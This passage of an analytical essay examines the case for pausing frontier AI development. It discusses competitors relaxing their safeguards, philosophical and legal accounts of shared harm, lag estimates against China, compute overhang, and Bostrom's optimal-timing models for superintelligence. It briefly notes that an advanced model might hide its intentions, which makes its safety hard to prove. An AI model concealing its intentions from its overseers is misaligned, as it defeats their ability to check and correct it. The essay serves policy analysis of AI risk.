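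Another argument for the change is that a company can more easily admit that a model is dangerous if it has not promised to stop. If crossing a threshold obliges it to stop, everyone who assesses its models knows the consequence of an unwelcome finding and may be tempted to explain the finding away. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, and might have found this harder to say if a pause had followed automatically.

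The same fact also counts against the change, because the admission was easier to make when less depended on it. Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even in cases they think shouldn't count, because a company rushing to release something will always find reasons for an exception. He would accept a more lenient rule given good evidence for it, but wants a much higher bar for changing the rules in response to an imminent event. Anthropic's collective action argument would justify a clause that it could use only after showing an outside party that a careless rival was about to overtake it. The argument doesn't obviously justify removing the promise before that had happened, and Anthropic says it still hadn't happened by July 2026.

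### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general form of the developers' argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his examples, a scientist thinks the world would be better without chemical and biological weapons research but takes a job in it, reasoning that somebody else would do the work anyway.

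Glover showed how such reasoning can go wrong when many people each do a little harm. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, people should count even a contribution too small to notice as a fraction of the total. A developer that reports "no material increase" in risk after each small relaxation of its safeguards makes the same mistake as the bandits.

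The scientist's case is harder, because somebody else would do all of his work if he refused. Glover considered the view, which he associated with the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a person should not take part in evil even if it will happen anyway. Someone who holds this view has reason to leave an AI company whatever its rivals do. So does someone who shares Carlsmith's thought that it may be unacceptable to be the one who destroys humanity. Glover did not think that refusing to take part could be an absolute rule, because it may leave other people worse off.

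Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y made his death more certain, since he would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. This principle also applies to the two companies whose models are each sufficient for an attack, so neither can excuse itself on the grounds that the other's model would have been enough.

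Parfit also proposed that the group that does the harm is the smallest one for which the harm would not have occurred if all its members had acted differently. Without a limit like this, we could add any innocent bystander to X and Y and blame all three.

This limit gives developers a better defence than simply claiming that they make no difference. In another of Parfit's cases, X gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then does something that saves another person's life but kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does this only because the man is already dying. Parfit held that X alone harms the man, because if X had not poisoned him, Y would not have killed him. A company could say that it resembles Y because it relaxed its safeguards only after a careless rival had made the harm inevitable, and because relaxing them did some good.

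To use this defence, the company must show that it would have kept its safeguards if its rival had, that the harm was going to happen anyway, and that its own act brought a real benefit. The second condition is the hardest to show because, unlike a poison that is certain to kill, a weakly protected model only makes an attack more likely, and a second such model usually makes it more likely still. The first condition is also doubtful if both companies are waiting for an excuse to relax their safeguards.

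Parfit's work also undermines a claim developers might make about their benefits. He imagines four people whose combined weight can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. One of them could instead save ten other people by himself, and a fifth person would take his place at the lift. He should leave, because then all 110 people survive. It would be a mistake to stay on the grounds that his share of the 100 lives is 25, which is more than ten. An AI company makes the same mistake if it claims a large share of the industry's medical breakthroughs when rivals would have made most of them possible anyway.

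### Several causes, each of them sufficient

Courts usually decide whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened "but for" that person's conduct. Meta used the same test in its framework to define a critical model. But when several people each do enough to cause the harm, the test oddly implies that none of them caused it. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, each act that would have been enough to cause the harm alone counts as a cause.

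Williams and colleagues apply this idea to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. AI developers could face similar claims if one victim suffers harm from several models, for example when people use them to make sexual images of her without her consent.

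A related rule covers cases where nobody can tell whose conduct caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed workers with asbestos cancers to recover damages from employers who had each materially increased the risk, although the workers could not prove which employer's dust was responsible. The victim of a criminal who had used several chatbots might likewise be unable to prove which one's help led to the harm, but the ruling was a narrow exception and courts might not extend it to AI.

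Liability also depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and a competitor baseline could hurt the company that uses it. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer that recognises a risk, then weakens its safeguards because a rival has none, can hardly claim later that it could not have foreseen the harm. Common industry practice may not excuse the developer either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

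These rules give companies a reason to keep their safeguards even when others do not, but only for harms after which someone can still sue and a company can still pay damages.

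## What would happen during a pause?

A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival is relying on what the rival has already released. Someone who argues for or against a pause has the harder task of forecasting what rivals would do next. During a pause, engineers would work on something else, companies would keep or cancel their chip orders, and competitors would decide whether to stop too, so the paused world would differ from today's in more than the missing training runs. A critic who expects China to take the lead and an advocate who expects researchers to use the time well are both forecasting these reactions.

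Most of the disagreement concerns four possible effects: rivals catch up, computing power accumulates, safety research speeds up or slows down, and the pause never ends.

### Rivals catching up

Recent estimates mostly put Chinese developers between four and twelve months behind American ones. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the gap at six to nine months and writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the gap at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage of his November essay reposted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining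 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The low estimate of four months is for models that anyone can download, and comes from a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

A forum discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) shows how people arrive at such figures. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October and scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The American model GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April, so the lag was six months.

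The time China would need to catch up with a paused American industry can differ from this lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader scored 100 in April and 120 in October, while the follower reached 100 in October and gains two points a month. The follower is six months behind but would need ten months to reach 120. The difference matters now because Amodei, among others, thinks progress at the American companies has sped up sharply since the summer. The lag also covers only released models, and a company may use a stronger one internally.

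Some Chinese sources claim a much smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. We can't work out from a percentage how long a pause would be safe unless we know how quickly scores rise. Moonshot AI said in July that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire answered that claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

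A country that stops or slows down alone can delay its work only by the length of its lead before a rival catches up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and China keeps its present pace. If the Americans stop, China catches up after six months. If they work at half speed, China catches up after twelve months, but the Americans will have done six months' work in that time, so the total delay is still six months. Abu Baker's suggestion of a one-month American slowdown is well within this limit, but a pause of several years is not.

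The calculation assumes that China would keep its pace without an American industry to follow, but it might slow down. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). If the strongest models stopped improving, there would be less to distil. In Gan's two-country model, most of the follower's early progress also comes from the leader.

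China might also put its effort elsewhere. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to industry constraints and government policy. But a pause that depended on a few Chinese companies holding back would be fragile, because many others could take their place. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier leaders and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Still, dozens of companies that together have a seventh as much computing power as America may not be able to replace all of the American work.

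A single company has far less time for a pause than a country does. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety when it matters most. An estimate of the gap with China is therefore of little use in judging a pause by Anthropic alone, because its nearest rivals are also American.

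### Computing power accumulating

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, companies could use everything they have accumulated at once, a problem critics call an overhang.

Under Anthropic's illustrative growth rates, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so a company can train with nine times as much effective computing power by the end of the year. Without a pause, it might get there in three steps, with each model using about 2.1 times as much as the last. After a one-year pause that covered only large training runs, it could make the ninefold increase in a single step. The new model would be no more powerful than the one the company would have had by then anyway, but researchers would have missed the chance to find its faults in two weaker versions.

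The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If companies also stopped research on algorithms, the gain would be threefold instead of ninefold. If they stopped buying chips as well, there would be almost no overhang. People could also agree in advance to resume in small steps, though competitors would have a reason to skip some.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post against any pause, makes nearly the opposite forecast. The author thinks that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". In that case companies would cancel chip orders and little computing power would accumulate. Critics can fear an overhang after a short pause and a collapse after a long one, but they should not count the full cost of both in the same scenario. Demand for existing services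 would make a collapse less likely. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause points out that companies could go on running the chatbots people already use. That would keep money coming in, but it would also keep companies buying chips.

The newest estimates suggest that people designing a pause should worry at least as much about continuing research as about training runs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports results from a model built by the AI Futures Project. Delaying one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about a twentieth of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

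Amodei has proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are uncertain and come from one model, but they suggest that a rule that never stops a training run can gain more time than halting a single run.

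Carlsmith sees a related difficulty for international agreements. Governments can monitor large collections of chips, but algorithmic research is much harder to detect. As algorithms improve, any computing power the agreement fails to cover becomes more dangerous. If efficiency kept tripling every year, somebody with a tenth of the computing power needed for a banned training run could match that run after about two years, provided they had the best algorithms. A pause that restricted only chips would therefore have to become stricter over time to remain as effective.

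### Safety research gained or lost

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

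Amodei's argument answers critics who said in 2023 that safety researchers needed more advanced models to study. But it also raises a new version of their objection. If today's models are so much more useful than those of 2023, next year's may be more useful still, and a company might do better to save its lead until then. Alexander makes this case in *Against SURA* (2026). He wants careful companies to stop just before they reach superintelligence, so that very advanced AI systems can help with alignment research.

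The choice between pausing now and pausing just before superintelligence depends on how much more productive the later research would be and whether the lead would survive. Suppose a group of companies has a six-month lead it could use for a pause, and research just before superintelligence would be three times as productive as research now. If the group waits and keeps its lead, it gets the equivalent of 18 months of today's research. If the lead shrinks to one month, it gets the equivalent of three months, half of what it would get by pausing now. Lifland and CA23 both give reasons to expect that the available lead will be short compared with the work required. Waiting also requires the group to recognise when superintelligence is close, and a mistake of a few months could use up the whole lead or make the pause come too late.

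A pause produces more safety research only if developers use the time for it. In Gan's model, a pause helps much only if the leader moves its research computing into safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that during the company's current delay, more than 100 technical employees moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects focused on alignment and related work. This is better evidence than a promise of how a company would use a pause, though it doesn't yet show what those employees will discover.

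An international pause could make such research harder. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers take further steps once they have shown that those steps are safe. Under green-lighting, the countries involved would find it difficult to run joint safety evaluations and approve new systems without sharing algorithms and other secrets. A complete halt is easier to agree on and to check, but it gives researchers fewer systems to study and provides no way to resume development.

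### A pause that never ends

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that people who ask for a short pause might get a very long one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Some moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, but others have become permanent. Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and that decision became part of a phase-out that closed the last plant in 2023.

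Barnett gave two reasons to expect AI to follow the German pattern. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, because it might hide its intentions, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. An overhang would also grow during the pause, and officials who feared a sudden jump in capabilities would be reluctant to end it. He added that computing gets cheaper every year, so enforcing a long pause might eventually take a worldwide police state. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, another essay from that debate, opposes even a successful global pause for this last reason, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

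Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. She compares it to someone on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it forever, and she sees no reason to assume that today's society can make this decision better than a later one. She also thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

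Grace and Barnett may disagree more about what "long" means than about the forecast. If a pause lasted 15 years and then ended, it would be one of the outcomes Barnett warned about, but Grace could still say that people had started again. Barnett's examples do not give a frequency either, since he chose them to illustrate two patterns and AI is worth far more money than human cloning. wolajacy would add that a pause can become permanent without enforcement if investors leave. But a country that expected a rival to restart would have a strong reason to restart first, so a global halt lasting many decades seems unlikely without strict enforcement.

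### What each side expects others to do

In the same dialogue, the supporter and the opponent of a pause have different pauses in mind. The supporter means one that both China and the United States observe, while the opponent keeps describing what China would do if the United States paused alone. The essays of autumn 2026 are more careful, but much of their disagreement still comes from different assumptions about how others would react.

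Alexander's essay started the sharpest exchange. He describes a Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last decades, and a Plan C for a world where the race continues. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful companies lasted. He supports Plan A but wants to keep Plan C available. He argues against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that careful companies and countries must stop, and their employees must quit, whatever anyone else does.

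Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Decker (2026) sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize. He says the sponsorship did not influence his views.

| Author | Proposal | What the author expects others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow the frontier through shared rules, without a halt | American rivals will slow down if rules bind them all; authoritarian states will build AI first if democracies stop |
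| Lifland | Pause AI research now, then negotiate with China | China may take the pause as a sign of seriousness and agree to a deal |
| Alexander | Seek a global pause, but keep a lead in reserve | Less careful companies will keep racing if careful ones stop |
| Irving | One company pauses, and resumes if nobody follows | Others might follow, and their response will become visible |
| Carlsmith | Prepare the means to slow down | Countries that distrust each other will cheat where they can |
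| Decker | Keep the leading companies ahead | Trailing companies will catch up and take more risks |

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps: each company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. Karpf himself objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep Anthropic ahead, so its rivals' approval of the general idea is weak evidence that they would accept a particular limit.

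Amodei also says that the United States would not necessarily lose its lead under coordinated pacing. This is plausible if China slows down too, or if export controls hold it back enough. If only the democracies slow down and China keeps its pace, their lead shrinks by a month for every month they gain. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He is comparing slower development under rules with a pause that he expects China not to join.

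Lifland accepts that the American lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, not the one or two that Amodei mentions. That is longer than the lead would last, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He therefore argues that the United States should pause first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree less about the size of the lead than about how long the safety work will take and whether an American pause could change China's plans.

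Irving's proposal applies similar reasoning to one company. A leading developer would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than writing a definition for a whole industry. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If other developers did not follow, it would resume training.

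If A can resume development, a failed pause adds less risk. In the earlier invented example, success cut the risk from 10% to 6% and failure raised it to 11%, so A's pause needed more than a one-in-five chance of success to lower the expected risk. Suppose instead that A resumes after a few months and failure raises the risk only to 10.25%. The pause then lowers the expected risk if its chance of success is more than one in seventeen.

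That advantage depends on A being able to tell whether its pause has worked. Rivals could make encouraging statements while training in secret, or wait for A to give up. Alexander's alternative, a promise to pause if others do, has the same problem. Irving argues that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a pause, because it commits a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do.

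Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to racing, because its supporters hurry to build dangerous AI on the grounds that they are the good side. Others can reason the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who wrote in September that if he held up model training, other companies' models "would develop all the same". Liu particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He and Alexander each treat the other side's progress as given, although each side's progress is partly a response to the other's.

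Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that Plan C needs preparation. But he doubts that moderate pressure on companies to stop would damage Plan C. He thinks it might even help, because a company whose employees object publicly may be more likely to use its lead for safety work. He also thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they appear to.

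Decker is less worried about the near future than any of them, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in at least the next three years. He expects AI companies to reduce the danger through costly precautions, such as closer monitoring and delays when something looks wrong. Only companies with a lead and some market power are in a position to take these precautions, so a pause that erased the lead would leave every company taking more risks. His argument counts against an open-ended pause by the leading companies, less against Irving's short pause, and not at all against a pause that the trailing companies also observe.

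Carlsmith's March 2026 analysis, which predates this exchange, explains why both camps can find support for their positions. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development a good deal, but he worries that in practice international restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments or provoke a backlash. He therefore puts much of his emphasis on "building the brakes", meaning developing the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows this is necessary. Such preparation is useful whether or not others cooperate, but only if it is complete before that evidence arrives.

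### What happened when people held back

Anthropic's current delay is the closest recent case to a unilateral pause. According to the Associated Press, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it. Amodei writes that the company postponed pretraining from November to January, and Rojas adds that the models already on sale are unaffected. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are so close together, while in Lifland's model the delay postpones dangerous AI by two or three days. Both can be right, because six weeks may set Anthropic back considerably relative to its rivals and still do little to postpone dangerous AI compared with a world without the delay.

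Nobody can yet say how rivals reacted. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so outsiders have had less than a week to see any response, and training plans take longer than that to change. A competitor that releases a strong model in January will probably have started work on it long before hearing about the delay.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to interpret. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped a release planned for October because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the middle of that month, replacing the withheld model within weeks. There is no sign that Anthropic released its model because OpenAI had held one back, and we can't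 observe what either company would have done if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. The case shows that a leading developer can withhold a finished model and remain near the front, but OpenAI did not halt training.

The American pause on some virus research lasted much longer. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once officials had a new procedure for reviewing such proposals. By early 2019 officials had approved two bird flu projects, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands. In May 2025 the government again suspended funding for dangerous research of this kind.

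Related work continued abroad. In 2017 scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and their American collaborators reported building bat coronaviruses with spike proteins from other strains. NIH had partly funded the research and had decided in 2016 that it fell outside the pause. The project began before the pause did, so it does not show that foreign laboratories took over the halted American work. To measure substitution, we would need to know how many such experiments those laboratories would have done if American funding had continued, which nobody can observe.

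The case counts a little against the fear that every pause becomes permanent, since officials ended this one after about three years. It is a poor guide to whether rival AI developers would take up the work that others paused, because most of the affected scientists depended on public grants and few companies stood to make money by getting there first. Private investors supply most of the money for frontier AI, so a government that stopped funding it would barely slow its development.

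### What would change an estimate of substitution

Substitution occurs when rivals do more work because another developer has paused. A rival that carries on exactly as planned may catch up, but it does not replace any of the paused work. The risk from that rival's work would exist with or without the pause, so the fact that others "will continue" does not prove that a pause is useless, although people often cite it as proof. More useful evidence would show that rivals change what they do in response to a pause.

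To detect such a change, someone has to record forecasts of rivals' plans before the rivals learn of the pause. Before announcing a delay, a company could confidentially commission independent forecasters to estimate the dates and sizes of competitors' next training runs. Comparing these estimates with what competitors then do would be an imperfect test, since plans also change for other reasons, but without it everyone can explain a rival's next release to suit their own view.

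| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' large training runs | They start earlier or grow larger than forecasters expected | They stay on schedule, shrink or start later |
| The paused company's customers | They move to rivals, who spend the revenue on training | They keep using its existing models |
| Its staff and unused computing power | They go to other frontier developers | They go to safety research or existing products |
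| Chinese models after the crackdown on distillation | They stay about six months behind | They fall further behind |
| China's response to an American slowdown | It speeds up its largest projects | It accepts inspections or limits its own training |

If a rival responded by delaying its own training, the estimate would fall below zero, because the rival's delay would add to the effect of the original pause, as Irving and Lifland hope. Of these items, people can track only the lag of Chinese models before anyone pauses. If that lag grows as American companies block distillation, Chinese progress probably depends on American progress, and an American pause would slow both countries. Tighter export controls could also lengthen the lag, so analysts would have to compare Chinese developers that relied heavily on distillation with those that did not.

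## What does the world lose if advanced AI is delayed?

A pause would have a downside even if every rival joined it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and very advanced AI might find ways to prevent many of those deaths. People would also remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes that such AI might help prevent. Counting only the danger from AI leaves these existing deaths and risks out of the baseline.

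The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with a heart patient considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it, and so has to ask how dangerous the operation is and whether it would be safer next year. Bostrom objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person who plays it has nothing to gain.

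### The go/no-go rule

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He considers only people now alive and measures outcomes by the years they can expect to live. Let L₀ be their average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, L₁ their life expectancy after a successful launch, and x the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Never launching gives each person L₀ years. Launching gives L₁ years with probability 1 − x and nothing with probability x, so it raises life expectancy if:

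(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, or x < 1 − L₀ / L₁

He uses 40 years for L₀, because people worldwide live to about 73 and their median age is a little over 30. For L₁, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year. If that risk never rose with age, a person could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. The limit on x is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

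The result depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years for L₁. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, L₁ would be 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also considers improvements in quality of life. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year today, the limit would be 67%.

It also depends on a baseline in which superintelligence is never built, and few supporters of a pause want that. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, though much later, when it might be safer.

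### Launching later instead of never

To compare launch dates, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. That death rate corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. The loss from waiting is also about two points (0.025 × 0.8), and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses little more than one, so the best delay is 9.4 years.

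Bostrom's formula for the best launch date can be rearranged to show the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. People with the same life expectancies should therefore accept a risk of up to 97% if the alternative is never launching, but only about 19% if they can wait while research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

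Slow research makes waiting less useful. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch advanced AI once the risk is below 69%. If it halves every year, they should wait until it is down to about 3%, which takes less than three years from a starting risk of 20%. The longest delays come when the risk starts very high and research lowers it fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slowly to make it low soon.

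Three further assumptions change the best delay. The first is discounting, which means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. Bostrom's usual rate is 3% a year, which makes 1,400 years worth about 33 years today and 40 years worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never then falls from 97% to about 44%. The second is that life will be better after the launch, which raises that limit again. The third is that people may value ten extra years less at 1,390 than at 30. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a mild curve taken from health economics.

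The table gives the best delay when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above.

| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
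| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even with all these assumptions, people who start at a 50% risk should launch once the risk falls to about 21%. Someone who finds a one-in-five chance of extinction intolerable can accept this arithmetic and still think it leaves out something important.

### Fast development followed by a short pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time it takes to build a superintelligent system from any pause between building and launching it. He expects safety research to go much faster during that pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. Progress would soon slow, however, as researchers solved the easiest problems.

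In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research cuts the risk by 5% a year for the ten years before the system exists. Once it exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months and then falls to 25% a year for another year. The ten years of earlier research would reduce the risk by 40%, while the first 16 months with the system would reduce it by 48%. If the risk started at 20% and people could choose both when to build the system and how long to pause afterward, they should follow the strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building it as soon as possible and then pausing for 16 months.

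These rates are assumptions about a system that doesn't exist. Alexander's case for saving a lead until just before superintelligence relies on a similar jump in productivity. If researchers could learn nearly as much from today's models, there would be much less reason to hurry towards the finished system. Researchers may also have too little time to benefit from the jump. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its lead to take one, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, far short of 16.

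He also considers tests that could reveal how dangerous the system is. With such tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to set a launch date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when the system fails a test.

### Five years of delay against one point of risk

A simpler calculation compares the life-years that people now alive would lose in a five-year delay with those they would gain from a one-point cut in the risk of extinction. It uses these assumptions:

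- there are 8.3 billion people, and 170,000 of them die each day throughout the delay;
- a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone;
- a successful launch, now or later, would give everyone still alive another 1,400 years.

Launching now gives each person an average of 1,120 years of life (0.8 × 1,400). During a five-year delay, about 310 million people, or 3.7% of the population, would die. The rest would live through the five years and then face the same risk, so the average would be about 1,083 years. The delay would therefore lose 37 years per person, or roughly 310 billion years in total. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% would restore 13.5 years per person, or 110 billion in total, so the delay is justified only if it cuts the risk by about three points or more.

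The answer changes a great deal with what a successful launch brings.

| What success brings | Effect of the delay alone, per person | Gain from each point of risk removed | Cut needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | −37 years | +13.5 years | 2.7 points |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | +0.1 | +0.3 | None |
| The same, with life twice as good | −4.4 | +0.5 | 8.1 points |
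| 20 extra years, without discounting | +0.4 | +0.5 | None |

The two middle rows are measured in discounted years of life at today's quality. In the last row, the delay helps even if the risk stays the same, because most people still survive to receive their 20 extra years and the danger of an early death comes later for everyone. The case against waiting is strong only if success brings a very large benefit that the people who die during the delay would miss.

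The death rate in Bostrom's timing model is also too high. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 207 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day amounts to only 62 million. He chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, which assumes a constant risk of death, whereas the actual risk rises with age. At his rate, the five-year delay in the first row would need a cut of about ten points instead of 2.7.

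The simplification overstates the harm of waiting, though it doesn't affect the 97% limit, which depends only on life expectancies. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate lowers the acceptable risk in the basic model from 19% to about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. It would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

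### What Bostrom leaves out

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who already exist and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also treats the launch date as something a person could choose, though nobody has that control, and a badly designed pause could push development towards less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. He therefore says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

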